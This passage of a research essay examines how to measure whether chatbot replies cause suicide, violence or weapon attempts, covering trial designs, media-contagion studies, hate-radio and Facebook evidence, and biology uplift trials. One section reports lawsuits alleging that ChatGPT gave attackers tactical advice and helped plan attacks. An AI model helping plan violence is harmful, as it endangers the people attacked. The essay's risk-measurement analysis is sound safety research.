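Companies could run far larger trials by changing how they release new models. In a stepped-wedge design, researchers randomly divide people into groups and switch one group after another to the new treatment until everyone has it. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar mention this design as one alternative to ordinary trials. Software companies often release updates gradually to catch faults, so they would only need to choose the order at random, instead of by country or subscription, and count the right outcomes.

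Suppose a company has 100 million adult users and a new version of its chatbot that should be safer for people in crisis. It divides the users into four groups and switches one group to the new version each month. During the first three months, the company can compare users of the new and old versions within the same month, when a celebrity's death or a hard winter would affect both alike. At a base rate of 1 suicide per 100,000 people a month, about 3,000 users would die by suicide in those three months, enough to detect a fall of at least about 11 per cent. If the company could learn of only 1 death in 20, it could detect only a fall of at least about 40 per cent.

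Such a trial is easiest to justify when the release has to be gradual anyway. If the company already has strong evidence that the new version prevents deaths, it should not withhold that version from anyone to get a cleaner comparison. The company would also need a rule for stopping the trial if the new version turned out worse.

An experiment could randomize single protective features in the same way, such as whether the chatbot ends a conversation when suicide comes up or keeps talking and suggests a crisis line. It could also vary the wording of the crisis message or whether the chatbot checks on the person the next day. SPOT is a warning that a feature designed to protect people needs monitoring for harm, and that the analysis must include everyone, even people who turn the feature off.

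The company would also need to know what happened to its users. SPOT's researchers matched patients to state death records, and the Sydney team used a government centre that links hospital records. A chatbot company could ask users for permission to link them to such records and then randomize only those who agree. An independent body would match names and dates of birth to the records and return only the totals for each group, so the company would not learn who had died. People who agree may differ from those who don't, and many accounts have no real name, but the comparison between the randomized groups would still be fair.

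Restricting the trial to users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would give it much more statistical power. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show such signs. If they harmed themselves as often as SPOT's patients, a company would need about 56,000 people per group to detect a 10 per cent fall in recorded self-harm over 18 months. To detect a 10 per cent fall in deaths, it would need about 620,000 per group, so two groups would take roughly everyone flagged in a single week. The trial would probably need more people than this, because some flagged users are false positives and others are at lower risk than patients who report suicidal thoughts on most days.

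## What can observational data on text and suicide test?

Trials can't cover the texts that seem most dangerous. The best existing data on suicides that follow the publication of a text come from news coverage, because newspapers publish stories about suicide every day and coroners count the deaths. But editors don't choose their stories at random, and nobody knows which of the people who died had read them.

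### Celebrity suicides and stories of recovery

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe that people blamed for suicides across Europe. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled the better studies since then. In 14 studies of coverage of celebrities' suicides, total suicides were 13 per cent higher (95 per cent interval 8 to 18 per cent) in the weeks after the coverage, typically the first four.

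At a base rate of 10 suicides per million people a month, a 13 per cent rise means 1.3 extra deaths per million. No trial could detect an attributable risk that small. But news of a celebrity's death reaches a whole country at once, and death statistics cover everyone in it. In a country with 3,500 suicides a month, the rise would be about 455 deaths, while chance typically shifts the monthly count by about 60. The 1.3 per million is an average over all residents, so the added risk among people who read the coverage is presumably higher.

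A 13 per cent rise is probably too high an estimate for a typical celebrity. Studies of a single celebrity found an average rise of 17 per cent, while studies of several celebrities found 8 per cent. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that the single cases were often well-known entertainers. Researchers may also pick a case because deaths seemed to jump after it. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, which covers South Korea, warns that researchers often don't report how they chose their cases and may leave out celebrities whose deaths had little apparent effect. The meta-analysis also shows signs that studies with null results went unpublished. Three of its 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, and leaving out two of them reduced the rise to 10 per cent.

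Across five studies of suicide coverage in general, each additional article was associated with an estimated 0.2 per cent rise in suicides, with an interval from a 0.3 per cent fall to a 0.8 per cent rise. Even a small effect per article could matter because articles come in bursts. If the effects multiply, 30 extra articles could mean anything from 9 per cent fewer suicides to 27 per cent more. The studies also combined every kind of story, so harmful and helpful effects may have cancelled out.

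Reviews that count positive studies are less informative than reviews that pool the studies' results. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers, of which 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, 9 mixed results and 4 a protective effect. An older count across 55 studies found apparent harm in only 36 per cent.

The protective counterpart is the Papageno effect, named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, the first study of the effect found fewer suicides after news reports about people who had come through a suicidal crisis. Because such stories seem safe, researchers have also tested them in randomized trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler,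 Till and colleagues, 2022) found that these stories reduce suicidal thoughts among people with some vulnerability. The trials measured thoughts, which are an unreliable proxy for deaths, so the evidence on deaths is still observational.

### The Toronto study

One study looked at both kinds of story in a single city. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, used 6,367 articles that had suicide as a major focus. Thirteen publications popular in Toronto, all but one of them Canadian, ran these articles between 2011 and 2014. An earlier project had already coded each article for elements that Canadian reporting guidelines call harmful or helpful, such as a mention of the method or a message of hope. Hawley and colleagues used these elements to sort the articles by the kind of story they told:

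- An article counted as harmful if it reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide together with the method. There were 662 of the first kind and 2,220 of the second.
- An article counted as protective if it mentioned no suicide or attempt and included at least one helpful element: alternatives to suicide, sources of help, an example of a crisis that ended well, a message of hope, or advice on approaching someone at risk. There were 355 of these.
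- The other 3,130 articles fitted neither description.

For each article, the researchers took the coroner's count of suicides in Toronto in the week before publication and in each of the four weeks after. As they had predicted, suicides rose or levelled off after harmful articles, fell after protective ones and hardly changed after the rest.

The result is much weaker than it would be with 6,367 independent articles, because the four years contain only about 208 weeks. About 31 articles appeared each week, and all the articles from one week share nearly the same death counts. The analysis treated the articles as independent events, as earlier studies had done. If only the weeks are independent, the analysis could understate its margin of error by a factor of about five and a half. The weeks also overlap, because each article's counts cover five weeks, which leaves about 42 separate periods.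 A typical week had 14 harmful articles and fewer than two protective ones, so the deaths that followed a protective article had usually followed several harmful ones too.

Toronto also had too few deaths to reliably detect a 13 per cent rise. It recorded 947 suicides in the four years, or four to five a week, so such a rise would be one extra death every 12 days. Detecting it with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 1,000 deaths in the weeks after harmful coverage and another 1,000 in comparison weeks.

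A recession or a cluster of local suicides may both raise the number of deaths and give newspapers more to write about. Protective articles could look effective if editors print stories about helplines after an unusually bad week, because deaths will tend to fall back to normal afterwards whatever the stories contain. Protective articles were also more than twice as common in 2014 (130) as in 2011 (54), so anything specific to 2014 would affect them most. Hawley and colleagues say that they did not account for other possible causes and that their results don't establish causality.

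The rise in deaths after harmful articles grew by the fourth week, which also weakens the finding. This surprised the researchers, who mention chance as one explanation. An earlier analysis of the same articles looked only at the first week after publication and linked none of the protective elements to fewer deaths, so the protective result depends on how researchers group the articles and which weeks they compare. The study gives developers modest evidence about whether each kind of story raises or lowers deaths. It reports how well a model fitted the changes in deaths, but gives no number of deaths per article to check a simulator's probabilities against.

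Longer records don't avoid the problem. In *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, Mestas and Arendt (2023) had coders read 14,638 Austrian newspaper articles from 1819 to 1899 and found that suicide rates rose more in years with a lot of sensational reporting. But those articles correspond to at most 81 yearly suicide rates, and industrialisation and the decline of religion were also changing Austrian life during that century. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* found that newspapers reported more responsibly after Canada issued new guidelines, with messages of hope four times as common, but the number of suicides didn't change.

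### One method rises and the total does not

In 1991 a best-selling book recommended certain methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues found that in the year after its publication, suicides in New York City by one of these methods rose substantially, but neither suicides by other methods nor the overall rate changed significantly. A national study found a similar pattern. Between 1990 and 1991, American deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437 and deaths by another from 3,143 to 3,314, while the total number of suicides did not change.

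The usual explanation is substitution, in which people who would have died anyway switched to the methods the book recommended. If so, the book changed what its readers did, but its attributable risk of death was zero. A simulator that predicted many deaths from the book would then seem accurate if it were checked only against deaths by those methods.

The totals can't prove substitution, though. The two methods together account for 274 additional deaths. About 30,000 Americans a year died by suicide at the time, and two yearly totals of that size typically differ by about 245 through chance alone. Even if the book had caused all 274 deaths, the national total would have looked much the same. New York had roughly 625 suicides a year, so chance could easily hide a change of several per cent there.

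Coverage of celebrity suicides seems to add deaths rather than only shift them between methods. In 11 studies, suicides by the celebrity's method rose by an average of 30 per cent. If a quarter of all suicides used that method, this would raise the total by 7.5 per cent, so suicides by other methods would also have to rise to produce the 13 per cent rise in total suicides. This is only a rough check, because the two averages come from different sets of studies.

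The news may also hasten some suicides that would have happened anyway. The meta-analysis excluded studies that followed deaths for more than two months. If a third of the extra deaths in the month after the news would otherwise have happened later that year, the attributable risk is 1.3 in a million over the month but only about 0.9 over the year. A fair check of a simulator should therefore count suicides by all methods over the same period as the prediction.

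### Designs that come closer to cause and effect

Twenty of the 31 studies that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reviewed used an interrupted time series. The researcher collects monthly counts of suicides for several years before an event, then projects their trend and seasonal pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual counts and the projection. American suicides were lowest in February, rose over the summer and increased from year to year, so comparing August 2014, when Robin Williams died, with the previous February would have shown a rise even if he had lived. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* reports that the counts from August to December were markedly higher than in earlier years.

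This design assumes that nothing else changed the number of suicides at the same time. The assumption is fairly safe for a celebrity's death, because its timing is rarely related to how many other people are at risk. It is less safe for ordinary stories, which editors may run because suicides are rising. Researchers can test the assumption in a country where the celebrity was unknown, since a rise there too would suggest another cause.

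A self-controlled design compares each person with themselves at another time. Suppose a researcher checks whether each of 200 people who attempted suicide had a long late-night conversation with a chatbot in the week before the attempt and in a week one month earlier. Of the 200, 25 had one in both weeks and 125 in neither, and these 150 people don't affect the estimate. Another 35 had one only in the week before the attempt, and 15 only in the earlier week. The researcher would estimate that these conversations multiply the risk of an attempt by 35/15, or about 2.3.

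Anything that stays the same about a person, such as sex, childhood or long-term illness, cannot explain this result. The design assumes that nothing else relevant changed between the two weeks. This assumption will often fail for chatbots, because a person whose partner has just left them may both talk to a chatbot all night and attempt suicide.

An instrumental variable is something that changes who reads a text but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a fault cuts off a chatbot for one night in some regions. On a normal night 60 per cent of people in distress talk to it, but only 20 per cent manage to during the fault. If self-harm among people in distress is 2 in a million lower in the regions with the fault, a conversation is estimated to raise the risk by 2/(0.6 − 0.2), or 5 in a million. The researcher has to assume that the fault was unrelated to the regions' existing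 risk, and that it affected self-harm only by preventing conversations. The second assumption is doubtful, because losing a service people rely on may itself distress them. The study would also need about six times as many people as a trial in which everyone did as assigned, because the fault stopped only 40 per cent of people in distress from talking to the chatbot.

Domaradzki's review mentions older studies that found fewer suicides during newspaper strikes. But a strike removes all the news, not just stories about suicide, so it is hard to know which missing stories made the difference.

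### Confounding by indication

News of a celebrity's death reaches people whether or not they were already in trouble, but people choose to talk to a chatbot, and many do so because they are in trouble. This can make chatbots look harmful even if they aren't, a problem called confounding by indication. The same problem is common in medicine, where people who take a heart drug have more heart attacks than people who don't, since they were already at higher risk.

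Suppose that in a population of a million adults, 20,000 are in a crisis in a given month, and that 1 in 100 of them attempts suicide, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. Half of the people in crisis confide in a chatbot, as do 2 per cent of everyone else, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk.

| | People | Suicide attempts | Attempts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confided in the chatbot | 29,600 | 102 | 3.4 |
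| Did not | 970,400 | 196 | 0.2 |

The harmless chatbot appears to raise the risk of an attempt 17-fold. Even if it had prevented a fifth of the attempts among users in crisis, it would still appear to raise the risk 14-fold.

The usual remedy is to compare people who were equally at risk beforehand, but this works only if the records show who was at risk. Suppose medical records identify half of the people in crisis. Among those people, users and non-users of the chatbot attempt suicide equally often, which is the correct result. But the other 10,000 people in crisis are grouped with everyone else, and in that group the chatbot's users still appear to have 14 times the risk. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses would therefore remove very little of the error.

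This matters for how developers train simulators as well as how they test them. A simulator that learned from these data would predict 3.4 attempts per 1,000 people who confide in the chatbot. That prediction is correct, so the simulator would pass a calibration test, even though the risk attributable to the conversations is zero. Similarly, replies that include a crisis-line number go mostly to people in crisis, so many suicide attempts would follow them. A guardrail that treated this correlation as causal could block the replies that help most.

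### Testing a simulator on past news

News coverage offers a developer a real, if limited, test of a reader simulator. It could work as follows.

1. The developer freezes the simulator, including its instructions and settings, and records the date on which its training data end.
2. An outside team chooses a city or country and a period that played no part in building the simulator, and collects every article about suicide from a fixed list of publications.
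3. The team replaces names, places and dates with neutral descriptions, such as "an internationally known comedian".
4. The simulator predicts the change in total suicides over the four weeks after each event, and ranks the events. The developer publishes these predictions before anyone compares them with the deaths.
5. A second team, which has not seen the predictions, estimates the actual changes from official counts with an interrupted time series.
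6. Both teams compare the simulator with a simple rule that predicts a 13 per cent rise after every celebrity's suicide and no change after anything else.

The last step matters because anyone can take the simple rule from the published literature. If a simulator does no better than the rule, the test gives no evidence that it captures anything about readers that isn't in the literature.

A simulator predicts what one reader will do, but the official counts cover everyone. In the fourth step, the developer therefore has to multiply each kind of reader's predicted risk by an estimate of how many such people saw the story. An error in those estimates would spoil the test of absolute probabilities, but would distort the ranking less if it affected all stories alike.

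Researchers also have to sort the articles by type, which used to take months by hand. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, trained language models on 3,202 labelled tweets to recognise types such as reports of suicides and stories of coping. The best models chose correctly among six categories about 73 per cent of the time, which was close to human performance. That is accurate enough to sort a large collection roughly, with people checking the important cases.

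Masking is difficult because a celebrity's fame seems to be part of the effect. The average rise was 17 per cent after entertainers' deaths and 8 per cent after those of other celebrities, so the descriptions have to convey how famous the person was. But a detailed description can let a language model identify the person and recall what happened next. The team could ask the model to name each person and discard the cases it identifies, but this would remove the most famous people, whose deaths have the largest and most easily measured effects.

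The simulator may also have memorized the published results. The simplest check is to compare its accuracy on events from before and after its training data ends, since a large drop would suggest memorization. The team could also rewrite articles, for example by replacing the celebrity with an unknown person, and see whether the prediction changes in the expected direction.

An error in the literature can also help check a simulator. Domaradzki's review says that an earlier meta-analysis, led by Niederkrotenthaler, found 2.6 extra suicides per 100,000 people in the month after a celebrity's suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, describing the same meta-analysis, give the figure as 2.6 per million. The larger figure must be a mistake, because it would more than triple the usual monthly suicide rate. A simulator that predicted a rise of that size would probably be repeating the mistake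 from its training data.

### How many events there would be

Such a test has few independent events. The 14 studies behind the 13 per cent figure covered 199 celebrity deaths, but 135 of these were in two Japanese studies, and one American actor's death appears three times. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* examines the same death in a fourth set of national records. Studying one death in several countries helps show how different populations respond, but the death still counts as one event.

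If a simulator's training data ended in early 2026, none of these deaths can provide an uncontaminated test, because they all happened years before that. One of the Japanese studies counted 109 celebrity suicides in 22 years, so a year of new data from a country like Japan would provide about five events.

Suppose the true effects of celebrities' deaths typically differ by 5 percentage points, and a simulator's predictions correlate with them at 0.5, which would make it useful but far from perfect. In a country with 3,500 suicides a month, a test would need about 33 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the simulator ranks them better than chance. Collecting that many would take nearly seven years in one country, or one year across seven countries that mostly have different celebrities.

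In a city the size of Toronto, chance shifts a four-week count of about 18 deaths by 24 per cent, which is much more than the differences between events. The same test there would need about 720 separate four-week periods, or 55 years. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* reports on 218 Toronto articles from November 2018 to October 2021 that researchers have already coded. These articles could serve as held-out texts, but the three years contain only about 39 four-week periods. A developer should use national death counts if possible, even if nobody has yet coded the corresponding articles.

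Passing would show that a simulator can rank widely read news stories by their effect on a whole population, and perhaps roughly estimate that effect. It would be weaker evidence about conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot adapts to one person over many exchanges, while a news story gives every reader the same words. We would also learn little from the test about which readers are most at risk, because the death counts can be broken down by age and sex but not by state of mind.

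### Linking conversations to health and death records

Hawley and colleagues could not show that anybody who died had read the articles, and they describe this as a limit of all such studies. Occasionally researchers can ask people who survive self-harm what influenced them. Domaradzki describes a British study of a television drama in which a character harmed themselves. Cases of the same kind of self-harm rose by 17 per cent in the week after the broadcast, and 20 per cent of the patients said the programme had influenced their decision. Researchers can't ask people who have died, but a chatbot company already has the text each user read and when they read it.

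If researchers could link these conversations to hospital and death records, they would know each person's exposure and could use self-controlled designs on a large scale. Suppose a certain kind of conversation doubled the risk of suicide in the following week and, as in the earlier example, about a quarter of the people who died had such a conversation in only one of the two weeks compared. Detecting the effect would take about 270 deaths, the number expected in a year among two million users at the American suicide rate.

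Linked conversations would still be open to confounding by indication, because people write differently in a crisis. But they would contain the best available information about each person's state just before a reply, which medical records lack. They would also include a natural experiment, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and can give different replies to users who have written much the same thing. If researchers had all of the chatbot's input, the remaining differences between its possible replies would be due to chance, as if people had been randomly assigned to them. Researchers could then compare what happened after each kind of reply, as estimating attributable risk requires. They would need as large a sample as in any trial, and a larger one if most of the random differences in wording were trivial.

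The main obstacle is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. It would help to ask users for permission and have an independent body match the records, as in a staged release. But researchers would have to ask in advance, since people who have died can't give permission, and somebody would still have to hold both sets of records for a time.

The companies also control the conversations, so outside researchers can use only what the companies release. Even a well-meaning company has reason to hesitate, because families suing it could use evidence that its product contributed to deaths. A regulator could require access, but the existing reporting laws in the European Union and California don't.

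As of late 2026, the best-known data on chatbots and self-harm still covered either the conversations or what happened to the users, but not both. The Danish and American reviews of psychiatric records had clinicians' notes but not the conversations, and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress had the conversations but not what the users did next. Morrin and colleagues were proposing that patients donate transcripts to be linked to their health records, which suggests that such linkage was not yet routine. A company may have linked its own data privately, but if so, it had not given outside researchers a result they could use to check a simulator.

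## What can be checked for violence and weapon-building?

Researchers can at least count suicides, and the person who died is the one who read the text. Victims of violence rarely know what their attacker had read, and the police may never find the attacker. Counting victims also doesn't show how many readers responded harmfully, because one attack can have several attackers and many victims. Even if every volunteer in a trial of violent propaganda consented, the trial could endanger strangers who had not.

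People who plan attacks also hide their plans, often for years. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites research on lone attackers who were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, with 80 per cent arrested more than a year after it. A study that followed readers for a month would record nearly all such people as harmless. The average also leaves out anyone the police never identified.

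There are few recorded attempts to obtain weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Righetti cites a database of 581 recorded attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and only 48 of those were by individuals. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, so 48 is too few, even before narrowing the count by what the attackers had read. Righetti adds that such databases probably over-represent successful attempts, because those are easier to notice.

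### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best-known evidence that broadcasts can cause mass violence comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked the signal in some villages and not in others. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa, 2009) used this variation as an instrumental variable and compared the number of people later prosecuted for genocide in villages with good and poor reception. In the final version of the study, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 per cent of the overall violence.

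In a country of about 7 million people, that is some 7,000 perpetrators per million, more than 2,000 times the attributable risk of 3 in a million that a dangerous chatbot reply might have. An effect this large shows up even in rough data. But it occurred while the state and its militias were organising the killing, so it is weak evidence about what the same words would do to listeners in a country at peace.

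In the same study, the broadcasts also raised militia violence in villages neighbouring those that could hear them, and these spillovers accounted for more than half of the militia violence that the station caused. A simulator that predicted every listener's response perfectly would have missed this violence. The attributable risk in a guarantee would normally cover only the text's reader, but for violence a developer would also have to model the people whom the reader recruits, provokes or frightens.

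The main criticism is that, without knowing people's listening habits, researchers can't infer how much they listened from whether they could receive the signal. A village can have a clear signal but few radios, or listeners who prefer another station. Another worry is that terrain may affect violence in other ways. Hills that block a radio signal may also slow down militias or keep officials away, and a village that is hard to reach may have had fewer prosecutions for the same amount of killing. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison is valid only if these factors were unrelated to reception once he had allowed for other differences between villages.

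### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz of the University of Warwick studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over two years. *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2018) summarises their work. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks rose more in municipalities where people used social media more. Müller and Schwarz compared municipalities that were similar in wealth, demographics, support for far-right parties, newspaper sales, number of refugees, past hate crime and number of protests. The link weakened when other news distracted people from the subject, which is some evidence that the posts, and not only local attitudes, contributed to the attacks.

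Nobody knows whether any of the attackers had seen the posts. Müller and Schwarz also lacked figures for how many people in each municipality used Facebook, so they estimated this from the number of local followers of Nutella's German page. That is a reasonable estimate of general use but a poor guide to who read anti-refugee posts. The 3,335 attacks are few for a comparison of places. Germany has about 11,000 municipalities, so at least two-thirds had no attack in the two years, and the result depends on a minority of towns.

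A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), examined the removal of hateful posts under the NetzDG, a German law that requires large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. It found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Removing text is closer to what a guardrail does than adding it. The timing weakens the evidence, because attacks on refugees in Germany had been falling since their peak in 2015 and 2016, and towns that started with more attacks had further to fall. The study's conclusion holds only if, without the law, attacks would have changed in parallel in towns with many and few far-right users.

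These studies, like those of celebrity suicides, concern text that reaches many people at once. They are evidence that hostile messages sometimes increase violence, and they give some idea of where. They can't be used to estimate how likely a particular reader is to attack someone after a particular message.

### Aggression in the laboratory

Psychologists can measure aggression safely because the victim is usually fictional. In one common task, a volunteer plays a reaction game against an invented opponent and chooses how loud a blast of noise the loser will hear. In another, the volunteer decides how much hot sauce a stranger who dislikes spicy food must eat. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a hostile or a neutral text beforehand, so they can test whether the text causes aggression, which is harder to establish from the German and Rwandan studies.

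It is hard to draw conclusions about assaults from noise blasts. The volunteers know that an experimenter is in charge, that the noise is harmless and that nobody will punish them. Someone who picks a loud blast may be competitive, bored or curious rather than aggressive. Researchers have also scored the noise task in dozens of ways, using the loudness, the duration, the first trial only or some combination, and those who try several can often find one that gives a significant effect by chance. A simulator trained on the published results would learn these chance effects along with the real ones.

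As with laboratory stand-ins for self-harm, researchers would first have to show that texts that lead people to choose louder noise blasts also lead to more assaults, which are hard to count per text. Until then, a simulator that predicts noise blasts accurately has only been shown to predict irritation. A developer could still discard a simulator that fails this test, since one that predicts the same response to an insulting message as to a kind one is unlikely to do better with worse provocations.

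### Surveys of support for violence

The political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that when polls ask Americans whether political violence is ever justified, the answers look alarming mostly because of the questions. Earlier estimates put support for partisan violence at 18.5 per cent, while the median of the team's own estimates was 2.9 per cent, according to an interview with Westwood in the newsletter Defusing American Anger, *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*.

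*A Threat Reconsidered* (UC Santa Barbara) explains how the figure grew. The surveys had no "I don't know" option, so inattentive respondents picked answers arbitrarily, and the scale counted four of its five answers as acceptance of violence. Someone choosing at random therefore had an 80 per cent chance of appearing to support it. If a fifth of respondents answered this way and 2.9 per cent of the others really supported violence, the survey would report about 18 per cent support. The false-positive floor is much higher here than the 4 per cent in the bleach survey because most of the available answers counted as support.

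Kalmoe and Mason, whom Westwood's team criticised, reply that both teams' tests show violent views shifting with the partisan context, which general aggressiveness or carelessness would not explain. This reply is compatible with the criticism, because a survey can greatly overstate support for violence and still detect a real difference between contexts, provided that careless respondents are equally common in each. A simulator checked against such a survey might therefore predict the direction of the difference correctly but be badly wrong about the absolute probability.

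Respondents may answer carelessly, and they may also understand the question differently from the pollster. A survey led by Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used an AI system to ask people follow-up questions about what they meant. In TribLive, he reported that almost 15 per cent said violence could sometimes be justified, but many were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 3 per cent meant the United States now, and after reading the interviews he thought even this was probably too high. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, contrasts the survey with a poll in which 24 per cent saw some instances where violence was justified.

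Two quite different methods both gave estimates of about 3 per cent, which is mildly reassuring, though the questions differed. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people, and only a tiny fraction of that number commit political violence in a year. As with suicidal thoughts, a text could double stated support without adding any attacks, or lead a few existing supporters to act without changing the percentage.

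### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

By late 2026, several violent attacks and plots had involved chatbots. For these cases, investigators and lawyers have both a transcript and a known outcome, a combination missing from the hospital records.

- After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which students and members of the attacker's family were among the dead, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over claims that the attacker had asked ChatGPT for tactical advice, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*.
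- A survivor of a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in August 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan it, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.
- Police in Massachusetts arrested a 17-year-old who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the killing of family members, as Charles (2026) describes in *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts*.

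Campaigners and officials have drawn strong conclusions from such cases. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, says that AI tools are making mass shootings worse, according to KFBK News Radio's *AI Report* (2026). On 3 December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards, as AP reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The prosecutors may well be right to ask, because a company can fix a chatbot that answered a would-be killer's questions without knowing how often such cases occur.

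However, the cases can't give a rate, because nobody has counted two other groups. The first is users who asked similar questions and hurt nobody, such as novelists, worried parents, gamers and people who were briefly angry. The companies could estimate how many there are but haven't published a figure. The second is attackers who never used a chatbot, who don't appear in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

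Some attackers would appear in chat logs even if chatbots had no effect. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* cites a survey in which around half of American adults used chatbots. If attackers used them at the same rate, investigators who searched the devices of 30 attackers would expect to find about 15 users. They would need to find at least 21 users to show clearly that attackers used chatbots more than other people. Even then, the difference might reflect age and sex, since young men commit most such attacks and probably use chatbots more than average.

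The conversations alone don't show how the chatbot's answers affected what people did. Someone who asks for advice on carrying out an attack has usually decided, or nearly decided, to do it before the chatbot writes anything. The answers might make the attack more deadly, bring it forward, dissuade the person or change nothing. A lawyer in a lawsuit has to argue for one of these effects, but a simulator has to estimate the probability of each, compared with what the same person would have done with a search engine.

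### What a simulator of violence could be tested on

The German data allow a fairly demanding test of whether a simulator can pick out dangerous text. A developer could give it the anti-refugee posts from each week, have it predict which weeks' posts were more likely to lead to attacks, and compare the number of attacks in the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of the weeks. With 3,335 attacks in total, a difference of about 10 per cent between the halves would be detectable if attacks were independent. Because one attack may inspire others, the difference would have to be larger.

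The test would have to compare towns with heavy and light social media use in the same week. A widely reported crime by a refugee produces both furious posts and attacks, so otherwise a simulator could appear to predict the violence just by recognising furious posts, without modelling readers at all. As with the research on celebrity suicides, the study is old enough that it may be in a model's training data, so new events would make a fairer test.

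A developer could also test a simulator against survey answers, with checks for inattention, and against people's reactions to provocation in the laboratory. All of these checks concern groups or mild behaviour. No existing data could confirm a simulator's estimate that a particular reader has a 2 in a million chance of violence after a particular reply.

### Willingness, ability and attempt

For weapon-building, the rare harmful response that a reader simulator should predict is the additional attempts a text causes, where an attempt means that somebody starts to build a weapon. Attempts are distinct from willingness, which is whether a person wants to build a weapon, and from ability, which is whether they could if they tried.

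A text can affect readers' willingness to do harm separately from their ability to do it. A manifesto might make a few readers want a weapon without teaching them anything. A clear answer to a technical question might teach thousands of students something useful and leave all of them as harmless as before. Willingness and ability also interact, because people are more likely to try something that looks feasible. Righetti notes that experts most often attribute the absence of epidemic terrorism to its technical difficulty, which is partly why people so rarely attempt it.

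Almost all the experimental evidence concerns ability. Researchers can give ordinary volunteers a legitimate task that resembles part of the dangerous work, let a random half use AI, and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is called uplift.

### Trials with novices

Early trials found little uplift. In OpenAI's test of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without AI (15 teams in total, p = 0.64), though the models dated from summer 2023, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

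The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five standard laboratory tasks. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI managed, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

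The trial is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. Other results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and an analysis done afterwards that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

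AI help had a large effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The study had only 57 people across its two groups, and some of them had experience testing language models.

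A reanalysis suggests that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing the work, explains only part of the gap between the two studies, though it is the usual explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task in the 2025 trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 31 ended up with a plan that could not have worked, and the models had frequently given wrong advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

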